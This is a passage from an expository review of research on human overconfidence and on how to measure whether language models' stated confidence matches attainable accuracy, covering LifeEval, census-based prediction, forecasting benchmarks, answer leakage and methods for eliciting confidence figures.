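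Tversky and Griffin found a similar one-sidedness in a task that doesn't require searching memory. They told 50 students that a coin was one of two types, one of which lands heads 60% of the time. When the other type was a fair coin, nine heads in 12 spins made the 60% coin 72% likely, and the students' median estimate was 75%. When the other type landed heads only 25% of the time, the same result made the 60% coin 99.8% likely, but the median estimate rose only to 80%.

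The students seem to have judged mainly how well the result suited the 60% coin and mostly ignored how badly it suited the alternative. This is a problem for the more precise version of Kahneman and Tversky's idea, in which confidence reflects how much better the chosen outcome fits than the others do. It also means a test of resemblance should measure how well the evidence fits each possible answer, not only the chosen one.

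### Selective feedback and deserved confidence

Neither explanation accounts for why the problem persists with experience. In *Confidence in Judgment*, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth (1978) argued that people who act on their predictions often see only part of the results.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of the applicants would do well if hired. An interviewer who chooses at random can expect about 14 of the 20 new employees to succeed. The interviewer never learns that about 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would have succeeded too, so the 14 successes look like evidence of good judgment. If the employer trains the new employees well and 17 succeed, the interviewer's record looks even better, although the interviews contributed nothing.

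If selective feedback causes miscalibration, people who quickly learn the results of all their predictions should be better calibrated. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and Griffin and Tversky noted in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2002) that the immediate feedback they get could explain this. By contrast, researchers have found overconfidence in physicians, clinical psychologists, lawyers and engineers. But these professions differ from weather forecasting in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

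Feedback is also not always enough to correct this confidence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Kahneman's work assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each candidate. The statistics described the assessments as a whole and seem not to have affected his impression of the next candidate.

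Gary Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuition works well, such as firefighting commanders. Other researchers in his field studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but interviews about specific cases revealed a range of cues, some new to the medical literature.

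Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgments. The environment must be predictable enough for its cues to be informative, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities. Fires and infections produce cues that people can learn with experience. The officer assessments met neither condition well, because they had little relation to later performance. Kahneman and Klein also concluded that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, so people cannot use it to check whether the conditions hold.

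### Tricky questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. Griffin and Tversky attributed it to neglecting the weight of evidence. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), the final report on the same project, says that people base their confidence on the balance of arguments for and against each answer. If the arguments become less reliable but their balance stays the same, people become less accurate but no less confident.

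Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued instead that experimenters create much of the overconfidence by choosing misleading questions. In their theory, people answer a question by using a cue. For example, they might judge which of two cities is larger by which one has a team in the top football league. Their confidence matches how often the cue gives the right answer in the environment they know.

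Suppose the cue picks the larger city in 80% of all pairs where only one city has a team, and people are 80% confident whenever they use it. They will be well calibrated on a random sample of such pairs. But a quiz-writer who prefers surprising answers might choose 50 pairs in which the cue works and 50 in which it fails. The same people would then be right 50% of the time and overconfident by 30 points. If the quiz-writer chose only pairs in which the cue works, people would be underconfident by 20 points. Item selection alone can therefore produce a hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that overconfidence disappeared when they used randomly sampled pairs of German cities.

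The argument also applies to tests of whether people underreact to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that a survey of 21 papers lists over 500 experimental treatments of one common kind, and all used evidence that was right at least 60% of the time. Researchers had tested only fairly informative evidence when they concluded that people usually underreact.

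Griffin and Tversky tried to avoid trick questions by asking about the future. In their 1990 manuscript, 111 students judged 12 events that would be settled within two weeks, such as whether a football team would win or tie its next two games. Their average confidence was 77%, and they were right 62% of the time. However, the experimenters still chose the events, and with only 12, one or two surprising results could have lowered everyone's accuracy, however many students took part. The published paper reports a better test, using randomly drawn pairs of American states, in which people were still overconfident.

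Gigerenzer and colleagues also pointed out that overconfidence shrinks greatly or disappears when people estimate how many of their answers are right overall. Tversky considered this consistent with his own theory. Someone judging a single answer can think about the arguments for it, while someone estimating a total has to consider how well they usually do. People can therefore be very sure of each answer while knowing that many are wrong.

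Random sampling can show whether people are overconfident on average, but the illusion of validity is a different claim. The reader of 200 sketches in the earlier example was not overconfident on average, yet ignored how reliable the sources were. The coin study also doesn't depend on tricky questions, because Bayes' rule gives the correct answer for every sample.

### Random error

*Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, 1994) showed that random error in people's stated confidence can make them look biased when they are not.

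For example, suppose a person makes 270 predictions. She has a 60% chance of being right on each of 90 predictions, a 70% chance on each of another 90 and an 80% chance on each of the rest. The chances she states are right on average, but in each group they are 10 points too low for 30 predictions, correct for 30 and 10 points too high for 30. If each set of 30 comes true at exactly the expected rate, the results are as follows.

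| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 18 | 60% | −10 points |
| 60% | 60 | 39 | 65% | −5 points |
| 70% | 90 | 63 | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +5 points |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | +10 points |

A forecaster whose confidence is accurate on average but includes random error will look overconfident when she is sure and underconfident when she is unsure, because of regression toward the mean. Suppose the true chances of success for her predictions are 60%, 70% and 80%. Every prediction she rates at 90% is then one where the error pushed her answer up. If a tester groups the predictions by their true chance of success instead of by her ratings, her average confidence in each group matches the true chance, and the apparent bias disappears.

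Luck can also imitate the hard-easy effect. Suppose ten people answer many equally difficult questions, and each person has a 70% chance of being right on every question and states 70% confidence. By chance, some questions will get only five right answers and others will get nine. A tester who uses these results to label the questions "hard" and "easy" will find 20 points of overconfidence on the hard questions with five right answers and 20 points of underconfidence on the easy ones with nine.

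Human judgment contains a lot of random error. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test profiles. Goldberg fitted a statistical formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula that copies how a clinician weighs the evidence can do better only because it weighs the evidence the same way every time.

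Random error can't explain everything. Errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low leave average confidence unchanged, as in the example. But random error can raise the average near the bottom of a scale. For example, someone guessing between two answers can't state less than 50% confidence in the one they choose, so any error must be upward. It is hard to see how such errors could explain the coin study, where samples with the same correct answer received median answers of 92.5% and 60%. If both samples had the same kind of error, their medians would be equal.

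### When people do better

People sometimes take sample size into account. In Kahneman and Tversky's hospital problem, one hospital has about 45 births a day and another has about 15, and people are asked which recorded more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more, but most people get it wrong. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, found that people do much better when such problems concern a single day.

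Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared studies that offered three possible answers. In 29 studies of problems about many repeated samples, the median share of correct answers was 33%, no better than guessing. In six studies of problems about one sample from each source, the median was 76%. They attribute the difference to people's intuition that a larger sample gives a more accurate estimate, which does not extend to how the averages of many samples are distributed. They also mention experiments with three sample sizes in which the two kinds of problem were equally difficult.

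This result is compatible with the coin study, because people can know that more evidence is better without knowing how much better it is. The students in that study did treat a larger sample as somewhat better evidence, since the estimated power for weight was 0.17, which is above zero.

Critics have also questioned the standard for what counts as base-rate neglect. McKenzie's review of research on judgment and decision making describes Michael Birnbaum's objection to the problem of the cab and the witness. The court tested the witness with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, but on the street, a witness who knows that one colour is rare might report it only when the evidence is especially clear. Under Birnbaum's assumptions, such a witness would be right 82% of the time when reporting the rarer colour, close to the 80% that people typically answer. People may therefore be making a reasonable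 assumption about the witness, though their answers don't show that they are.

*Regression to the Mean* provides further evidence in people's favour. In three of its four experiments, predictions were mainly consistent with regression overall. But participants' explanations often relied on causes, so they may have been right for the wrong reasons. The paper recommends predicting a value halfway between the evidence and the average. In the editor's problem, this gives sales of 30,000, which is much closer to the regressive prediction of 20,000 than the matching value of 50,000 is.

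The 1973 studies gave participants no feedback, and this became typical of later work. Lejarraga and Hertwig analysed 604 experiments and found that research after 1974 relied mainly on written descriptions. Neglect in a written problem is therefore weak evidence about how people judge after seeing many similar cases and their outcomes.

### Overreaction to weak evidence

Recent work suggests that people misjudge how informative evidence is even when sample size isn't a factor. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people a single piece of evidence about which of two equally likely possibilities was true, and varied the accuracy of such evidence across 16 levels. People overreacted to evidence that was right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to evidence that was right more than two thirds of the time.

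Augenblick and colleagues call this informativeness "signal strength", but it combines what Griffin and Tversky called strength and weight. If S is the log-odds that the evidence justifies, people on average responded as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76

Evidence that should produce 55% confidence therefore produces about 56.5%, and evidence that should produce 90% produces about 83%. People respond correctly to evidence that should produce 64%, overreact to weaker evidence, and underreact to stronger evidence. The errors for weak evidence are small in percentage points, but people treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as informative as it was.

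The researchers propose that people perceive informativeness imprecisely, and so treat all evidence as closer to moderately informative than it is. Consistent with this, people whose perceptions varied more made larger errors in both directions, and errors shrank as people gained experience with the task.

A similar pattern appeared in markets, where people have much more at stake. The researchers used over five million sports bets and over four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. When someone updates a probability correctly, it moves, on average, as much as uncertainty falls. Market probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was uninformative, and generally too little shortly before the outcome. Market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the experiment's.

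Imprecise perception of this kind can't replace Griffin and Tversky's theory, because it would predict equal confidence after five heads in five spins and 19 in 33, which are equally informative. Augenblick and colleagues also varied the number of pieces of evidence and found, as Griffin and Tversky had, that people reacted too little to quantity. People therefore seem to make both errors. The same person will tend to appear overconfident in a test that uses only weakly informative evidence and underconfident in one that uses only highly informative evidence.

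### Controls for any test

A tester should define the population of questions and then draw from it at random. If the questions come from an existing quiz, its author may have favoured surprising answers. If a tester keeps only the questions that people or models often get wrong, overconfidence is almost guaranteed. Constructed cases are still useful for testing whether confidence responds to reliability, but the average overconfidence measured on them applies only to those cases.

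The tester should measure difficulty independently of the answers under test. They can use one group of people to identify the hard questions and another to measure overconfidence, but it is better to set difficulty in advance, for example by replacing a known share of the evidence with material about someone else. The tester should include both weak and highly informative evidence, and vary how informative it is separately from how well it fits an answer. The description should explain how the evidence arose, so that an answer like the one Birnbaum defended doesn't count as an error.

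To separate random error from bias, a tester has to ask for confidence more than once. In the example of 270 predictions, the tester could group the predictions by the person's first answer, then compare each group's accuracy with the average of a second, independent answer. The predictions first rated at 90% would average 80% the second time, which equals their accuracy, so the apparent overconfidence would disappear. A real bias would appear in both answers, so the second average would still differ from accuracy. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, but a language model can answer the same question many times with no record of its earlier replies.

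## Choosing predictions whose attainable accuracy is known

To test whether a language model's confidence takes account of attainable accuracy, a tester needs predictions whose attainable accuracy is known. Most ordinary question sets are unsuitable because every question has one correct answer that a good enough model could give. Attainable accuracy is therefore 100% throughout, and only the model's knowledge and skill limit how often it is right.

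Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared models on 86 logic questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% and got 36% right, so it was 50 points overconfident. Another OpenAI model, o3, stated 82% and got 97% right, which made it 15 points underconfident. The models stated almost the same confidence, and the contrast comes from their different levels of skill at logic puzzles. Every question contained all the information needed to answer it, so the comparison doesn't test whether either model becomes less confident when the evidence is poor.

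Ordinary questions also become less useful as models improve. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, pointed out that an accurate model has to be highly confident on such questions to be calibrated. For example, the best models in the study by Michael and colleagues got 97% or 98% of one set of science questions right. If one of these models had 97% confidence in every answer, it would look almost perfectly calibrated on those questions. But it would be badly overconfident about people like Steve, whose occupation nobody could name more than 71% of the time in the earlier example.

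### Four kinds of task

Testers can instead use outcomes that even an ideal forecaster would often get wrong. If a yes-or-no outcome has probability p given the evidence, attainable accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. Four kinds of task let testers find p or a close approximation.

| Task | Source of attainable accuracy | What can leak from training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented problems | Bayes' rule, exact for each problem | Well-known problems of the same form | Writing problems with only one reasonable reading |
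| Outcomes with published frequencies | A frequency table | The table, but not individual outcomes | Finding a suitable table |
| Census or survey outcomes | A statistical model trained on many records, which gives a minimum | Individual records | Obtaining the records and training the model |
| Future events | Unknown, so testers use market prices or expert forecasts for comparison | The outcome, if the model's training data is recent enough | Waiting for results or archiving old evidence |

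### Invented problems

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a program that generates problems with known answers. Each problem lists past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, then asks how likely the outcome is in a new case. The probability depends only on T, the number of features present:

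P(outcome) = β₀ + β₁T

Here β₀ is the probability when no features are present, and β₁ is the increase for each feature. For every value of T, the list contains 50 cases that match the formula exactly. Suppose there are three features and both β₀ and β₁ are 20%. The outcome then occurs in 10 of the 50 cases with no features, 20 of those with one, 30 of those with two and 40 of those with all three. A new case with two features has a 60% chance of the outcome, so attainable accuracy is 60%.

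GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors with zero or one feature when they reasoned before answering. Errors in models' probabilities appeared with three features and grew with five.

Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to a different question, because the models aren't told that only the number of features matters. In the example, about 17 of the 50 cases with two features have the same two features as the new case. If the outcome occurred in 12 of those 17, a model that relied on them would answer 71%. When Sun and colleagues scored answers against this rule of using only cases with the same features, the models' losses fell. Birnbaum raised a similar objection to the cab problem.

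A model can also choose the right answer but be wrong about its probability. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes problems in which the exact probability of each of four possible labels can be calculated from stated counts. Jev, a model designed to make decisions, picked the most likely label but overstated how likely it was. On problems that also required updating on new evidence, Jev was right 67% of the time, while language models that reasoned first were right 82% to 100%.

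Simple games of chance are another option, but they can test how well a model produces random outcomes instead of whether it is overconfident. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) compared the true probabilities in scenarios such as a coin flip with token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns internally to the text of its possible answers. The two often differed for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek models. But a model that nearly always writes "heads" when asked to flip a coin may still correctly state that heads has a 50% chance.

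A program can easily produce thousands of invented problems with numbers that appear in no training data. But textbooks have reprinted the classic engineers-and-lawyers problem and the cab problem, with their solutions, for decades, so a tester who adapts them should change the story as well as the numbers.

A more serious weakness is that these problems supply every number the model needs, so a model that works step by step can calculate the answer. The same model may still fail to lower its confidence when a personality sketch comes from a source described only as doubtful, because it then has to judge how much the doubt matters.

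### LifeEval and published frequencies

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test in which the model has to supply the frequencies itself. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25 and asks for a best guess of his age at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within a given radius of the true age. The 808 questions vary the person's sex, minimum age and the radius, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

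The test doesn't follow any real people. The researchers calculated the probability that each guess is right from a life table published by the US Social Security Administration. For each sex, the table gives qᵢ, the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The probability that someone who has reached age a will live to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

Multiplying Sᵢ by qᵢ gives the probability of dying at age i. The probability that a guess of k is within r years of the truth is the sum of these products over the ages from k − r to k + r.

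For example, take a man who has reached 90, and suppose that the chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92, for those who reach each age, are 16%, 18% and 20%. A guess of 91 is within one year of the truth with probability

0.16 + (0.84 × 0.18) + (0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20) = 0.45

A model that guesses 91 should therefore be 45% confident. Attainable accuracy averaged 56.8% over the whole test.

The researchers tested 11 models in a preregistered study. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have released newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

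On the hardest questions, with a radius of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a radius of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the true probability rose by 82.

The models behind these averages differed widely. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged .94 for the reasoning models and .48 for the others. The researchers also measured how much overconfidence increased as attainable accuracy fell, expressed as a slope. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did, and a slope of 1 that confidence hardly changed.

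| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Yes | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| o3 | Yes | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | No | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
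| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | No | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

All the models except the smaller Llama came within four points of the best attainable accuracy, 56.8%. They differed mainly in how well their confidence matched each guess's chance of being right. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same accuracy and the same average confidence, and both were about 10 points overconfident, but Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question far more.

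Luck in sorting the questions can't explain the pattern, because the life table fixes the difficulty of each question before any model answers.

Models may have seen the life table in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in all 8,261 answers, and it found clear use of specific table values in 22% of them, including over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Knowing the table can't raise accuracy above the ceiling, because the table doesn't show when a particular person will die, but it does mean the test partly measures recall and addition. Recall probably isn't the only reason reasoning models did better, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 clearly used table values in only one of 751 answers and still had a slope of 0.18. However, a model could use the table without mentioning it.

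The researchers spent only about $1,500 on LifeEval and five other question sets combined, including $942 to run the two Llama models.

LifeEval directly tests whether models neglect attainable accuracy when they state their confidence. A guess of 78 suits a 25-year-old man equally well at every radius, but its chance of being right changes greatly with the radius. The questions contain no personal details that could make one answer seem more fitting than another, so LifeEval can't show whether confidence follows resemblance. It also states the radius, and a model could respond well to such an obvious sign of difficulty but still overlook an unreliable source.

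### Census and survey outcomes

Records of real people provide more of the detail that LifeEval lacks. Cruz and colleagues gave language models ten facts about an American from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People who match on all ten facts can have different incomes, so no predictor can always be right.

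No published table covers every combination of ten facts, so the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on 1.5 million records and tested it on 160,000 others. It was right 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for always answering "below $50,000", and its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated. Attainable accuracy is therefore at least 82%.

The study's 17 language models, which had no training on these records, were much worse calibrated when the researchers used token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 24 points with token probabilities, but 5 points when the researchers asked it to write out a probability. How a tester obtains a confidence figure can therefore matter as much as the choice of task.

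Additional training to follow instructions also changed the token probabilities. Before this training, Llama 3 70B was 7 points underconfident on average. Afterward, it was 22 points overconfident and no better at distinguishing high earners from low earners.

Cruz and colleagues also varied the amount of evidence. They gave two versions of another model, Mixtral 8x7B, two facts about each person, then added two more at a time. Both versions were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. But the instruction-trained version gave much more extreme probabilities than the other at every stage, even when the facts revealed little about income.

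Calibration also depends on the population. The prompts specified that the survey covered US residents in 2018, because someone described by the same ten facts would have a different chance of earning $50,000 in another country or year. If the prompts omitted this, a model might sensibly assume a different population, and a tester could mistake that assumption for a fault in the model's confidence.

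Census records are public, so a model might have memorised some of them and recognise a person from an unusual combination of facts. Using a survey published after the model's training data ends would rule this out. The language models took about 500 hours of computing on specialised chips, but a tester who wants to study a different outcome would find it harder to get a similarly large set of records than to get that computing time.

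Later studies found similar problems on other data. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 31 datasets. The models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, and often too high or too low across the whole range, but more extreme predictions tended to be more accurate.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) covers inferring voters' ethnic group from their names. This task is closer to the librarian problem because a name can strongly suggest a group even where that group is rare. In Florida, GPT-4o's token probabilities were overconfident, with an average calibration gap of 16 points, compared with 10 for a standard method based on census tables. The calibration results in both papers come from models released in 2024, so they may not apply to current models.

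### Future events and market prices

Nobody knows the attainable accuracy for an election or a football match, so testers usually compare models with a prediction market such as Polymarket. Traders there buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract implies a probability. A model that does worse than the price has missed or misjudged something that traders knew. But the price doesn't show the highest attainable accuracy, because a better forecaster could beat it.

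The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave several models the same saved search results for 144 prediction-market questions from September 2026. The market scored 0.176, and the models scored from 0.208 (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 0.244 (Claude Sonnet 5). Events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability near 5% happened 38% of the time.

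A model can forecast less accurately than the market without being overconfident. When Tao and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four models, the result was as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The researchers traced most of the larger gaps between the models and the market to missing information.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) let eight models do their own research and compared their forecasts with Polymarket's on 54 questions. Six models scored close to the market, and three of those scored slightly above it, though 54 questions are too few to show that they were better. On the full set of 287 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its average calibration gap was 11 points, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

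The accuracy of skilled human forecasters is another possible yardstick. ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early Brier scores of about 0.10 for superforecasters and 0.12 for leading models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

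Comparing a model's forecasts with the market's may reveal little about the model's own judgment if it can see the market price. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. On a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for win, draw and loss, the betting market scored 0.4688 and the models scored from 0.4705 to 0.4828. But the models could look up the odds, and Claude Opus 4.8 cited them in every forecast. All four models' probabilities of a win for the first-listed team correlated with the market's at .97 or higher. For this reason, Tao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues removed market prices from the evidence.

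### How answers leak into forecasting tests

Waiting for events takes time, so many testers ask models to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In parametric leakage, the outcome was in the model's training data. In feature leakage, the evidence supplied to the model includes information from after the forecast date. Either can hide overconfidence, because the leaked information can make confident predictions correct.

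*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore what they knew still had an advantage on events from before their training cutoff (the date when their training data ends), even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction. The paper recommends using only events from after the cutoff.

Restricting a web search to older pages doesn't work reliably either, because websites update pages without changing their dates. Tao and colleagues repeated searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using date filters to exclude newer pages. Depending on the search service, the results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a better Brier score with the most revealing results (0.080) than with results saved while the questions were still open (0.224).

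Collecting evidence that contains no information from after the forecast date takes work. Tao and colleagues saved search results every two days while their questions were open. Wang and colleagues combined about 20 million news pages captured before their forecast date with web pages that another model had screened for later information. Even with such evidence, a set of past questions can't be used to test newer models trained on data from after the forecast date.

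The cutoff date used to select questions also must not be earlier than any tested model's training cutoff. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without search on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions classed as after the cutoff, four Claude models beat a constant forecast of the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033 on the Brier score. However, that group starts on 30 June 2025, and the paper lists later training cutoffs for three of the four models. Some answers may therefore have been in the training data, so even this small advantage may be overstated. Li and colleagues also had no market prices, so they could not tell how much better a forecaster could have done.

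For a model without search, the fair comparison is with the market price at its training cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses this price because the final price reflects news from after the cutoff.

The choice of past questions can distort measured calibration even if nothing leaks. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) kept only markets for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that eventually won. The evidence in this set is more reliable than in ordinary forecasting, the reverse of a set of trick questions, so a well-calibrated model could look underconfident. The researchers also balanced the outcomes to about half "yes" and half "no", although 83% of the original resolved markets had ended in "no". A model that correctly relied on the original base rate would lose points.

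### Why one surprise proves so little

In the World Cup study, one model gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway, a draw 25% and a Norwegian win 20%. Norway won 2–1. The model's review labelled the forecast incorrect and attributed the error to overweighting Brazil's squad depth. But outcomes with a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so Norway's win doesn't discredit the forecast, just as one false statement didn't discredit the judge in the earlier example.

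A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and even in a group of forecasts, chance affects how many come true. If n independent predictions each have probability p of being right, the standard error of the share that are right is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The most accurate models in the World Cup study picked the right result in 68% of the 104 matches, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. All four models looked underconfident, with average calibration gaps of 7 to 12 points, but luck could account for much of this. The betting market's favourites also did better than their odds implied, and those given about a 62% chance won 78% of the time. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 330 matches, or more than three World Cups.

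LifeEval avoids this problem because the life table gives the probability that a guess is right. If a model is 34% confident in a guess that has a 10% chance of being right, it is overconfident by 24 percentage points on that one question.

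## Getting a confidence figure from a model

A tester can get a confidence figure from a language model in at least five ways, and they can give very different results for the same answer. LifeEval used a percentage written by the model. Other methods use probabilities computed inside the model or count how often it repeats an answer.

### One question, five methods

Suppose a tester asks a model about Steve again: "An area has 20 farmers for every librarian. A description fits 80% of the librarians and 10% of the farmers. Steve fits it and has one of these two jobs. Is he (A) a farmer or (B) a librarian?" The better answer is A, which has a 71% chance of being right. The table shows invented results for a model that chooses A.

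| Method | Result | Confidence in "farmer" | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 for "A", 0.03 for "B" | 57% or 95% | Access to token probabilities |
| Stated number | "A, 75%" | 75% | The reply |
| Stated distribution | "Farmer 70%, librarian 30%" | 70% | The reply |
| True-or-false query | 0.60 for "True", 0.15 for "False" | 80% | Access to token probabilities |
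| Agreement | 18 of 20 replies choose A | 90% | Many replies |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To measure token probability, the tester asks for only the letter of the answer and reads the probabilities for the first token. In the example, "A" and "B" share 60%, and the other 40% belongs to words that might open a sentence, such as "The". The tester can report the raw 57% for "A" or divide it by the 60% total for valid letters, which gives 95%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compares the two definitions on 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The average calibration gap differed by 15 points between them, or 11 points after the researchers corrected an inconsistency in how they identified the model's answer.

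To get a stated number, the tester asks the model to write how likely its answer is to be right, either in the same reply or in a follow-up. An early example is *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which trained a model to write a percentage or a word after each answer. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as confidence levels than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". According to *CALIBER* (2026), a number given before any reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while a number given afterwards estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right.

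For a stated distribution, the tester asks the model to give every option a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that listing several candidate answers in one reply leads a model to compare them instead of judging only one. This format also shows which option gains probability when another loses it.

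In a true-or-false query, the tester shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of "True", which researchers call P(True). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of common variants of each word, such as "True" and "TRUE", because the model treats them as different tokens. Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" gives 0.60/0.75, or 80%, in the example. Reasoning models may write other text before the rating, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out, and the tester then has to find the position where the rating appears.

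To measure agreement, the tester asks the same question many times with random sampling of tokens switched on, and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence figure. This works with any model but requires more queries.

These methods don't all measure the chance of being right. A model that always correctly picks "farmer" as the better guess would score 100% on agreement, although the guess is right only 71% of the time. It could also give "A" a token probability of nearly 100%, because "A" is the best reply. Neither figure would show that the model was overconfident about Steve. Instruction training teaches models to give the best answer, which may be partly why it made token probabilities so extreme in the census study by Cruz and colleagues. The true-or-false query can have the same problem, because "True" is the better one-word reply. The model is asked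 directly for a probability only when it states a number or a distribution, so those two methods are best for predictions that even the best guesser would sometimes get wrong.

### How much the choice of method matters

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated numbers with token probabilities on the same questions. Their main analysis used five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and included 500 difficult questions with ten options each. They asked for the stated number both as a decimal between 0 and 1 and as a percentage. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

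| Model | Accuracy | Stated decimal minus accuracy | Stated percentage minus accuracy | Stated decimal minus token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 60 | 32 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 61 | 70 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 78 | 77 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 71 | 70 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 67 | 65 | 34 |

Every model's stated confidence was far higher than its token probabilities. Llama's token probabilities roughly matched its accuracy, so a tester could find it well calibrated using those, or 60 points overconfident using its stated percentages. The figure for stated percentages is less certain because it comes from only one version of the question prompt. On four easier sets of questions, neither method was consistently better calibrated, and in the census study GPT-4o mini's stated numbers did better.

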